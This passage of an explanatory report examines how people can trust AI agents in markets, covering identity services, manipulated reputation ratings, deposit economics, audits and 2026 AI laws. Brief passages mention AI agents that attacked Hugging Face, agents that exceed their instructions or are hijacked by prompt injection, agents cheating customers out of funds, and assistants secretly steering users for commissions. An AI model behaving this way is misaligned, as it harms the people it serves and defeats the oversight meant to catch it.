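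| Reputation | Ratings and past conduct | False identities and colluding raters can distort it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limits make the agent less useful, and it may escape them |

Unlike the others, constraint limits the damage whether or not the agent deserves trust. Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. The helper's $50 limit is a constraint if the payment system enforces it.

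The protocols combine these models differently. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in which each agent publishes a card listing its skills, relies mainly on claims and constraints. This works for companies that already know each other but gives little protection against a stranger who lies on the card. AP2 uses briefs, proofs and constraints. ERC-8004 offers reputation, proof and stake, but an agent can skip most of these unless its customers require them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many agents registered under ERC-8004 but little substantial activity.

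Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. They recommend proof and stake for actions that could do serious harm, credentials to establish identity, and reputation as an additional signal. They base this on an analysis of the designs, not on trials. How well their recommendation fits depends on the danger. Proof is the natural remedy for a seller that secretly changes its AI model. A constraint, such as a rule that keeps a spare generator running whatever the forecast, would be more useful against a power shortage on a hot evening.

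### The missing public identity service

The dispatch agent could check the seller's credential only because it recognised the issuer. Within one company this is easy, since the company can issue credentials to all its own agents. Strangers' agents need an issuer that everyone accepts. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards for this were mature but no widely trusted issuer existed. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify agents it does not control, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

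Reid and colleagues compare this to the problem that Let's Encrypt solved for websites. Let's Encrypt is a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right site, and its certificates are now almost universal. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to build an equivalent for agents, but none had taken on the job.

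Withdrawing a stolen credential is also hard, because the issuer does not know everyone who might check it. Decentralised systems therefore usually make credentials expire quickly. A credential that lasts a day still gives a thief up to a day to use it. But if credentials last five minutes, each agent needs 288 new ones a day, and an issuer serving a million agents would have to sign more than 3,000 a second. Reid and colleagues note that constant reissue works poorly for long-running agents.

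NIST is working on part of the problem. The February paper by Booth and colleagues concentrated on agents inside organisations and left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort, which would exclude the forecast seller. NIST has since added consumer uses. In October it published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but somebody else would still have to issue the credentials.

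Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is closer to a public service. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, an operator first proves that it controls an internet domain, such as example.com, and then receives certificates for its agent. The registration goes into a public log. Anyone who deals with the agent can check that it holds the right key and that nobody has revoked its registration. Eleven organisations are involved, including Cloudflare and the domain company GoDaddy, but Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts.

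ANS gives every version of an agent its own name, which would help the buyer notice an announced change of model. An operator that changed the model secretly could keep the old name, so the buyer would still need attestation or a proof. Domains are also cheap, and controlling one does not show that the owner is honest or that a court could find them.

A government could tie agents more firmly to people and companies. Singapore is considering a national registry of agents, and in October four technology companies demonstrated a system for checking agents' identities across independent platforms, which they developed with the country's media and technology regulator. The minister Jasmin Lau said that "agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. One member of parliament wants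 the registry to link each agent to an accountable organisation and to the activities it may carry out. She also wants it to connect with other countries' systems. Otherwise, it would be little help to a Singaporean buyer whose forecast came from an agent abroad.

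## Reputation and deposits as evidence of good conduct

The forecast seller's earlier customers know whether its forecasts turned out to be right, which the power company could not learn from cryptography. If 200 customers have bought from this agent and 190 were satisfied, the company has a reason to pay the $40.

A reputation system gathers this experience by asking clients to rate the work of agents they hire. It combines the ratings into a score, which the next client looks at when deciding whom to hire. Unlike laboratory results, the ratings come from real jobs, including jobs on the hot evenings that the testers left out. But clients can rate only what they notice. They will notice a wrong forecast the next day, but probably won't notice if the seller passed their data to a competitor.

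The score also gives the seller something to lose. Suppose a good score brings in $400 a week more than a newcomer earns, and the seller could save $50 by sending out last week's forecast with a new date. If customers would notice and ruin the score, the seller would lose more than it saved. This works even if the seller has no conscience, which makes reputation attractive as a control on software. But the money belongs to the agent's controller, so the threat of losing it works only if the controller wants that income and can correct the agent.

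### When a new name costs nothing

A seller with a ruined reputation score can drop its name and register again under a new one. It can also register 100 names at once and use 99 of them to post praise for the other. Names that one party controls but presents as independent participants are called Sybil identities, and software makes them very easy to create.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that much cooperation survives even when people can change their names freely, provided newcomers accept poor treatment from established participants for a while. Suppose customers pay a new forecast seller $10 instead of $40 for each of its first 50 forecasts. A cheat who starts again under a new name then loses $1,500 each time, so a fraud that brings in less than that is unprofitable. An honest newcomer also loses $1,500.

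This waste is hard to avoid. Friedman and Resnick model many players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that in this setting no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change) sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does.

Customers can therefore treat strangers well only if the market makes new identities expensive or scarce. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, covers payments for identities and commitments to keep a single one. A $1,500 registration fee would deter the cheat as effectively as the dues did, and customers could pay newcomers the full $40 from the first day. But a newcomer without $1,500 could not enter the market.

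### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004, the draft standard for agents on Ethereum, lets anyone register an agent for the price of a blockchain fee. It has one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, is the first study to cover the standard on several blockchains. The researchers collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, downloaded the files they linked to, and compared them with records of x402 payments. They counted 173,473 agents.

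Most of these agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no description file. Across the three blockchains, only 3% to 15% had a valid file that declared at least one service, and a declared service may not work. The same sentence about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" described 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. Some bulk registration is innocent, because a platform may register identities for its customers. One account on Base had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

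To find Sybil identities among the reviewers, the researchers looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They then traced each chain of funders back to its source and flagged reviewers that shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
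| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder does not prove fraud, and neither did the linked wallets in Ling and colleagues' payment data. An exchange may send money to thousands of strangers from one address. But the behavior of some groups is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote about three quarters of all the ratings.

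Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by nine on BSC. Xiong and colleagues think much of the activity on Base came from programs working through long lists of agents, whereas the 20 linked wallets on BSC repeatedly rated the same 312 agents. Flagged ratings on Ethereum were targeted more selectively, and 81% of the rated agents that offered a service, the ones a customer is most likely to hire, had received at least one.

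### Four conditions for a useful score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions a score must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and found that the ratings on ERC-8004 met none.

To be comparable, ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose their own labels and numbers, so some give stars out of five, others give percentages, and hundreds of entries on Base record an agent's revenue in dollars. Even under the label "review", some reviewers seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging a 4 and an 86 is meaningless if the 4 was out of five.

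A few reviewers must not be able to move the score wherever they like. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating can change the average to any target τ, as long as its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but it would not prevent the slower method of raising an average by adding perfect scores. Among ratings that already appeared to use that scale, the median agent needed one more score of 100 to raise its average above 90.

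For ratings to be evidence of good conduct, each must come from a real job. On every blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. During the period, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the type that x402 uses. The evidence that reviewers did supply was no help, because the registry does not check it. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the Base ratings that claimed proof of payment and the same share of those that offered no evidence.

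Finally, faking a score must cost more than the faker can gain. On Base, a fake rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents, 259 times as much. The comparison is rough because a faker would not capture all of that money. The low median also suggests that very little had depended on these scores so far.

The standard's designers warn that the plain average is open to Sybil attacks, and they never offered it as a measure of trust. Anyone who requests a summary has to say which reviewers to count. The designers expected other services to judge the reviewers and calculate better scores. A few exist, such as Helixa, which scores agents on Base by its own method, but the researchers found that the general system for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

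The third registry, which would record the results of independent checks, might have compensated for weak ratings. But by 13 May the researchers had found no working deployment of it on the main networks of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), an earlier survey of one blockchain, also describes that registry as not yet meaningfully populated.

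Even honest ratings can end up attached to the wrong agent. A developer on Ethereum's discussion forum objected that the language model is not part of an agent's registered identity, so an owner could replace the model and keep the score. The identity is also a transferable token, so an owner could build up a good record and sell it to someone who intends to cheat.

### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend hiding inactive agents and fixing a unit and a range for each label. They would replace the average with a measure such as the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about as many ratings as everyone else combined. They would also limit the influence of any one reviewer (one had rated the same agent 1,181 times) and of any group with a common funder. Reviewers would have to point to a real payment or task, and influencing a score would cost more when more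 money depended on that score.

These changes would make faking harder, but the researchers have not built or tested them. Proof of payment does not rule out fake customers, because a seller can pay itself, as in the circular payments that Ling and colleagues found. A limit on groups with a common funder would become less effective once fakers funded their wallets from unrelated sources. A limit for each person or company would be harder to evade, but it requires a widely accepted identity service, which agents still lack.

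A perfect record would also be only modest evidence that an agent can be trusted with a critical function. Suppose all 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent were genuine, independent and favourable. By the rule of three, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 500. The power company needed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to use its dispatch agent without a check, and it would need evidence from dispatching power rather than from the small jobs that had earned the ratings.

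### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Honest ratings can create a problem of their own. Customers hand more money to an agent with a good name, so the agent has more to run off with. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that weighs this temptation against the business it would lose. They also allow for a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Their condition for a single period uses six quantities (κS and κR are each one symbol):

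- v is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in the period. It rises with the agent's score and with the amount of evidence behind the score.
- θ is the share of v that the agent can take by cheating.
- f is the fee for honest work, as a share of v.
- κS is the stake, as a share of v.
- a is the cost to the agent of tying up one dollar of stake for the period, such as the interest it could have earned elsewhere.
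- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating, for example under a new name.

A cheating agent takes θv but loses its stake and has to start again, so it ends up with (θ − κS)v − κR. An honest agent earns its fee minus the cost of tying up the stake, which is fv − aκSv. Subtracting one from the other shows that cheating pays more in this period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

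Suppose an agent places orders worth $10,000 a month for its customers and could steal half of that money. Its fee is 5%, a dollar of stake costs it two cents a month, and a new identity costs $20. Then θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a = 0.02, v = $10,000 and κR = $20. Without a stake, cheating gains

(0.5 − 0.05) × 10,000 − 20 = $4,480

When the agent was new and handled only $40 a month, cheating would have left it $2 worse off than honest work. Its good record then raised the amount it handled to $10,000 a month, which made cheating tempting.

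The stake that removes the gain is the one that makes the left side of the condition zero:

κS = (0.5 − 0.05 − 20/10,000) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.457

The agent would have to deposit about 46% of the money it handles, or $4,571. In practice the deposit would need to be slightly larger, because the condition leaves out the cost of doing the job well. If good work costs the agent $200 a month in computing, cheating saves it that money too, and the deposit has to rise to about 48%.

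### The value of future business

An agent that cheats this month also gives up later fees. How much this matters depends on how the agent values the future. Let β be what a dollar next month is worth to it today. If business stays at $10,000 a month, an honest agent without a stake can look forward to fees worth

500 + 500β + 500β² + … = 500/(1 − β)

If a cheat never works again, the example becomes:

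| Value today of a dollar next month (β) | Value of all honest fees | Gain from cheating without a stake | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $4,480 | 46% |
| $0.80 | $2,500 | $2,480 | 28% |
| $0.90 | $5,000 | −$20 | none |

A patient agent needs a smaller deposit, and a sufficiently patient one needs none. But Friedman and Resnick's problem arises again if a cheat can buy a new name for $20 and win back all its customers by next month. It then loses no later fees, so the gain from cheating returns to $4,480 however patient the agent is, and the deposit has to go back up to 46%.

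Gatta and colleagues also solve a fuller version, in which the agent chooses every period whether to cheat and, if it stays honest, how much effort to put into its work. Its reputation changes with its conduct. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, they find that a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat if θ is greater than f/(1 − β) and reduces it if θ is smaller. In the example, the dividing line is β = 0.9. The money an agent could steal and the fees it could earn both grow in proportion to v, so whether a better reputation makes cheating more tempting depends on how patient the agent is.

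An agent's incentive to cheat also depends on how much of its reputation it would keep afterwards. In the calculations, agents that had to start again from almost nothing after a fraud generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations than agents that kept their name and part of their record. A long record that survives misconduct therefore protects the cheating agent more than its customers.

Larger stakes generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was the best choice. In one set of calculations, the agent could steal 70% of the money, earned a fee of 6%, and valued next period's dollar at 90 cents. A stake of no more than 30% was enough to eliminate cheating, while the one-period condition would have required about 61% from an agent with the best possible reputation. But the smaller figure depends on the agent's patience, which a customer cannot observe.

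These results come from a model of a calculating agent, not from market measurements. The model also assumes that a cheat is always penalized.

### Who bears the cost of a stake

A deposit costs honest agents money every month, even if they never lose it. In the example, tying up $4,571 costs the agent $91, nearly a fifth of its $500 fee. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never raises the effort of agents that stay honest and may reduce it, because a good reputation then earns them less. They conclude that a market should set the lowest stake that still prevents fraud. They also suggest paying interest on deposits, which would lower a.

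The deposit has to be larger if cheating sometimes goes undetected. If customers catch the agent in the example only half the time, and it loses the whole deposit when they do, the deposit must be about 93% of the money it handles to remove the one-period gain from cheating, compared with 46% when they always catch it.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of agents, gives a similar calculation for a high-risk task. An agent could gain $100,000 by cheating, the system has an 80.5% chance of catching it, and a cheat forfeits only a third of its deposit. The deposit needed is

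$100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000

An honest agent gets this money back when it finishes the task, but it needs the money up front. According to the proposal itself, only those with cheap capital, such as institutions and groups that pool their funds, could sensibly take such work. A small developer with a better and more honest agent might have to leave the job to a richer competitor. The stakes in the proposal's prototype, by contrast, are so small that running ten Sybil identities would cost about $25. The proposal includes a warning that these stakes give no real protection where serious money is involved.

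Escrow, which holds back payment until somebody has verified the work, much as Xu's smart contracts would, is easier on poor sellers because they can offer some security without having savings. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists it among several possible penalties. But escrow protects the client only up to the price of the job. If a competitor had paid a seller $5,000 to send a false forecast, losing a $40 fee would not deter the seller.

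### Who decides that an agent cheated

When an agent's task is an exact computation, a program can decide whether the agent loses its deposit. A developer on Ethereum's forum describes a system called AgentChain, in which a worker locks up a deposit and returns a result that anyone may challenge within a set time. If someone does, the two sides narrow down where their calculations diverge, round by round, until they isolate a single step, which the system then checks. Eleven rounds are enough for a computation of four billion steps. The winner collects both deposits.

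Whether a forecast came true does not show whether the seller was honest, because a good forecaster will sometimes be wrong about tomorrow's demand and a dishonest one will sometimes be right by luck. A rule that punishes every wrong forecast will make honest sellers lose money on bad days, and they will raise their prices or leave. To punish only dishonesty, someone has to examine what the seller did and judge whether it was honest. The Ethereum standard ERC-8004, titled "Trustless Agents", includes "trusted judges" among the possible validators.

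Judges can also be wrong, and making them risk their own money does not necessarily help. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for checking AI systems' work, human auditors vote on each piece. The design counts a vote against the consensus as incorrect, and the auditor who cast it may lose a deposit. Auditors with lower reputations are more likely to lose theirs. The penalty encourages care when most auditors are right. But an auditor who alone spots a subtle fraud has a financial reason to vote with the others, and a new auditor with little reputation runs the greatest risk by objecting. If AI models did the voting, their shared errors could make the consensus wrong in the cases where somebody needed to object.

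Deposits also deter only those who stand to lose them. A criminal who takes over an honest agent through prompt injection doesn't own its deposit and won't mind forfeiting it. An agent that misreads its instructions isn't weighing gains against losses. Its controller may test it more carefully with $4,571 at risk, and the deposit can compensate the victims, but the agent can still make mistakes.

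Using deposits to control how agents behave is still mostly a proposal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two technologies, finds that agents have so far used decentralised systems mainly for payments. It describes managing agents' conduct through financial penalties as an opportunity for research.

Even a well-judged deposit covers losses only up to its own amount. If an agent with a $4,571 deposit caused the $999,000 blackout, the victims could recover less than half a percent of their loss from the deposit. To recover the rest, they would need to find a person or company that a court could order to pay.

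## Making the people who control AI answerable

Schneier wants the law to reach the people behind an AI system well before a court has to make them pay for a blackout. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Companies profit when customers mistake a service for a friend.
2. Left to the market, companies will build AI systems to serve themselves and will spend too little on protecting their customers.
3. People can therefore rely on strangers' AI only if the law makes companies behave predictably, as health codes do with restaurants.
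4. The law should bind the people and companies behind an AI system, because they build it, train it and control it.

Schneier does little to explain his claim about the market. The usual explanation is that customers will not pay for a quality they cannot see. Suppose an assistant books ten million hotel rooms a year, and its maker earns $30 million from a hidden $3 commission on each booking for steering users towards certain hotels. A competitor that refused these commissions would have to charge its users more, and those users could not tell from the answers that they were getting better advice.

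Markets do reward some good behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and any company has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, since customers would notice. They are much less likely to notice a hidden commission. Schneier's claim is therefore most convincing for loyalty and security against rare attacks, where a customer can use a bad service for years without finding out.

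He also sees a problem with his own solution. Governments already struggle to regulate corporations, and he asks why anyone should expect them to do better with AI. He replies that they have to, which is a reason to try but doesn't show that they would succeed.

### What each remedy would change

Transparency laws would make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. If the assistant's maker had to disclose its hotel commissions, it would lose some users over them. The effect depends on users reading the disclosure and having another assistant to switch to.

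A company that spends $5 million a year on security is at a disadvantage against a competitor that spends nothing, as long as neither suffers an attack. A minimum security standard that binds both companies removes that disadvantage.

Schneier also wants companies that control personal assistants to owe users a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges a lawyer to act in a client's best interest. Courts can often make a disloyal fiduciary hand over secret profits even if the client cannot prove a loss, so a company that secretly took hotel commissions could lose them once a user proved they existed.

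Schneier wants penalties large enough to make trustworthy behaviour pay. Like deposits, penalties have to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If regulators catch only one in ten companies that each take $30 million in hidden commissions, the fine has to exceed $300 million for honesty to be more profitable on average.

His last remedy is public AI models, which universities, nonprofit groups or governments would build and anyone could run. A company's model does not count, even if it is free to use or open source. Companies would go on selling their own models, but customers who suspected that a model secretly served the company's interests could switch to a public one. But public models would have controllers too, and a government could use one to steer its citizens much as a company steers its customers. Schneier relies on political accountability to prevent this, so the remedy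 will work better in countries where governments are more accountable.

### How an audit can produce trust

Nobody can punish a broken promise without finding out about it, and customers cannot look inside the company. An independent audit sends in one qualified outsider on behalf of everyone else. Suppose the maker of the dispatch agent promises to repeat its tests before every change of model. An audit of that promise needs five things:

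- Access: the auditor sees the release records and the raw test results, and can question the engineers.
- A standard: "repeat its tests" has a definite meaning, such as 3,000 scenarios without a wrong decision.
- A suitable auditor: someone who knows enough to spot a missing test and loses nothing by reporting it.
- A published finding: the power company and its regulator can read what the auditor found.
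- A consequence: if the maker broke its promise, the power company can cancel the contract or the regulator can impose a fine.

The standard is the hardest of these to supply. At a hearing on a California bill to register AI auditors, the head of a campaign group compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses would not work without. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce replied that AI auditing still lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber has a point, because there is no accepted rule for how safe an AI agent must be. But an auditor can check a specific promise, such as the one about repeating tests, without a general standard.

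### When the audited company controls the audit

A clean report is only as informative as the audit's chance of catching a cheat. Suppose one maker in five breaks its promise, and the audit catches 80% of those makers and never accuses an honest one. The chance that a maker with a clean report is a cheat is then

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

This is much lower than the 20% customers would have to assume without the audit. But if the maker withholds the release records from the auditor, and the audit then catches only 10% of cheats, the chance is about 18.4%. Customers would see an equally clean report but learn almost nothing from it.

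The maker can get a similar result by choosing which audit reports to publish. If a cheating maker secretly hires five auditors, each with an independent 80% chance of catching it, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. If every cheating maker does this, a maker with a clean report has about a 14% chance of being a cheat.

Payment can distort an honest auditor's judgement too. An auditor who earns $1 million a year from a client, and hopes to keep the client for another five years, risks $5 million by writing a critical report. A rule against paying more for a favourable result does not remove this risk, because the client can hire someone else next year.

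Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to make auditors more honest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI companies, although it is harder to check how a company decided to release a model than to measure smoke a second time.

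AI auditors may also depend on the audited company for their tools. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models when it investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An investigator in this position needs the company's continued goodwill to finish the work, and Kim and colleagues found that some AI judges overrate models from their own company, though this does not mean METR's findings were biased.

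### What the law required at the end of 2026

Most rules for companies that build the most powerful models still rely on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts California's and New York's main AI safety laws and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group. Developers must assess their own risks and publish the results, but generally no outsider has to check them.

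Illinois goes further with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish the report and must justify any redactions.

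The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own written framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds. A developer that sets lax thresholds could therefore follow them and get a clean report.

The Illinois law also defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a mass-casualty weapon, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or an AI system escaping control. The definition does not cover a blackout that causes $999,000 in damage or hidden hotel commissions.

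Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The published report may worry such a company more than the fine, because customers and insurers can read it.

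California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring AI developers to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the legislature reduced the legal protection developers get for volunteering to be audited. An early version gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the law as passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Victims are better off, because a developer cannot defeat their claim just by producing a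 certificate, but developers have less reason to seek an audit.

California's second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They must also list any serious gaps in their access, so a company that withheld its release records could not get a report that looked complete. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

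Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act (2024) has let the European Commission demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, test the models itself, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The Commission decides when to use these powers, so verification is possible but not routine.

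The Act treats a power grid's AI differently, classing safety components of the electricity supply as high-risk, although lawyers could argue about whether an agent that dispatches power itself counts as one. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027. Even then, the supplier will normally assess its own system, so the law will not guarantee an outside check on software that could black out a city.

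Schneier supports the Act as a starting point but complains that it regulates the AI and not the humans behind it. He is only partly right. The Act's duties depend on the type of AI system, but they fall on the companies that supply or use it, and those companies pay the fines.

### Promises to let outsiders in

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

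The AI safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed leaves open questions of access, standards and consequences. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, although the companies promise to meet and develop standards. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories do acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

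The US government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary process that Trump ordered in June, but it keeps the review framework confidential. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged him to publish the framework. A secret review may give officials good reason to trust a model, but a power company that cannot see the standard or the result learns little from it.

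Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer scrutiny than a yearly audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice before a model went on sale that a team had skipped a test, while a yearly auditor might discover it months later. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually remove them, and evaluators who share an office with the engineers may come to share their assumptions.

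| Rule or promise | Does an outsider have to check? | What the outsider examines | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | None under this law, which penalises bad auditors |
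| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Only if the Commission decides to | Documents and the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | The companies promise it | Whether the company's controls work | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promise it | Whatever the company agrees to show | None |

Illinois therefore has the only compulsory regular check in the table, and that check covers the developer's procedures more than its agents' behaviour. The Commission can test behaviour but does not have to. A power company would not routinely learn from any of these measures whether a dispatch agent is right 99.9% of the time, nor would a traveller learn whether an assistant takes commissions.

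This may change, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, has a part on independent verification. The Illinois law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own rules, so a strong federal audit requirement could replace the state's without leaving a gap.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

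A system that passes a legal test may still not be trustworthy. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They think this oversimplifies trust, and they doubt that the Act can produce trust among citizens. They also warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

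An agent can be acceptable without being trustworthy to everyone it affects, because acceptability is a judgement about benefits and harms across the whole district, while trustworthiness concerns what a particular person can depend on the agent to do. Suppose a regulator accepts a dispatch agent that causes one blackout every five years, because the savings on fuel outweigh the damage. Most households might agree. But a household with a patient on a ventilator cannot depend on that agent without a battery, even if the regulator's decision was reasonable.

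Regulators still need a threshold, because they must either allow the agent or forbid it, and acceptable risk is a sensible basis for that decision. But it is a mistake to present that permission as a guarantee of trustworthiness. If the regulator publishes the figure of one blackout in five years, the patient's family knows to buy a battery, which they would not learn from a label saying "trustworthy AI". The criticism is more serious where suppliers assess their own systems, because the company that profits from the agent also judges whether its risks are acceptable.

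### When nobody can find the controller

Schneier holds that a human is always responsible for what an AI does, and will be for the near future. Even if he is right, a court has to find that person. Someone selling forecasts on an open payment network may use an anonymous wallet and run a model they downloaded for free. An auditor would then have no office to visit, and the Attorney General of Illinois could not identify anyone to sue.

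International agreements could make agents easier to trace. The computer scientist Sandy Pentland writes in *Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026) that he has joined academics working on the details of a US-China agreement to make AI agents in trade and finance trustworthy. The aim is an "interoperable architecture", meaning technical arrangements that work across countries' systems. He worries that even legal agents could set off bank runs or collapse a market. He is fairly optimistic about trade and finance because centuries of practice have produced broad agreement on how they should work, giving engineers a standard to build to. But he does not give the agreement's title, date or terms, so his account is weak evidence of what the two governments have promised. Tracing an agent to a foreign company would help a victim only if a court could make that company pay.

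Liability law can also get around the problem by making somebody else in the chain pay. If the power company relied on an anonymous forecast, the law could let the households sue the power company, which they can easily find. A company that expects to pay for its suppliers' mistakes has good reason to turn away suppliers it cannot identify.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. If they cannot identify any of these, they can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor can become liable if it fails to do so within a month.

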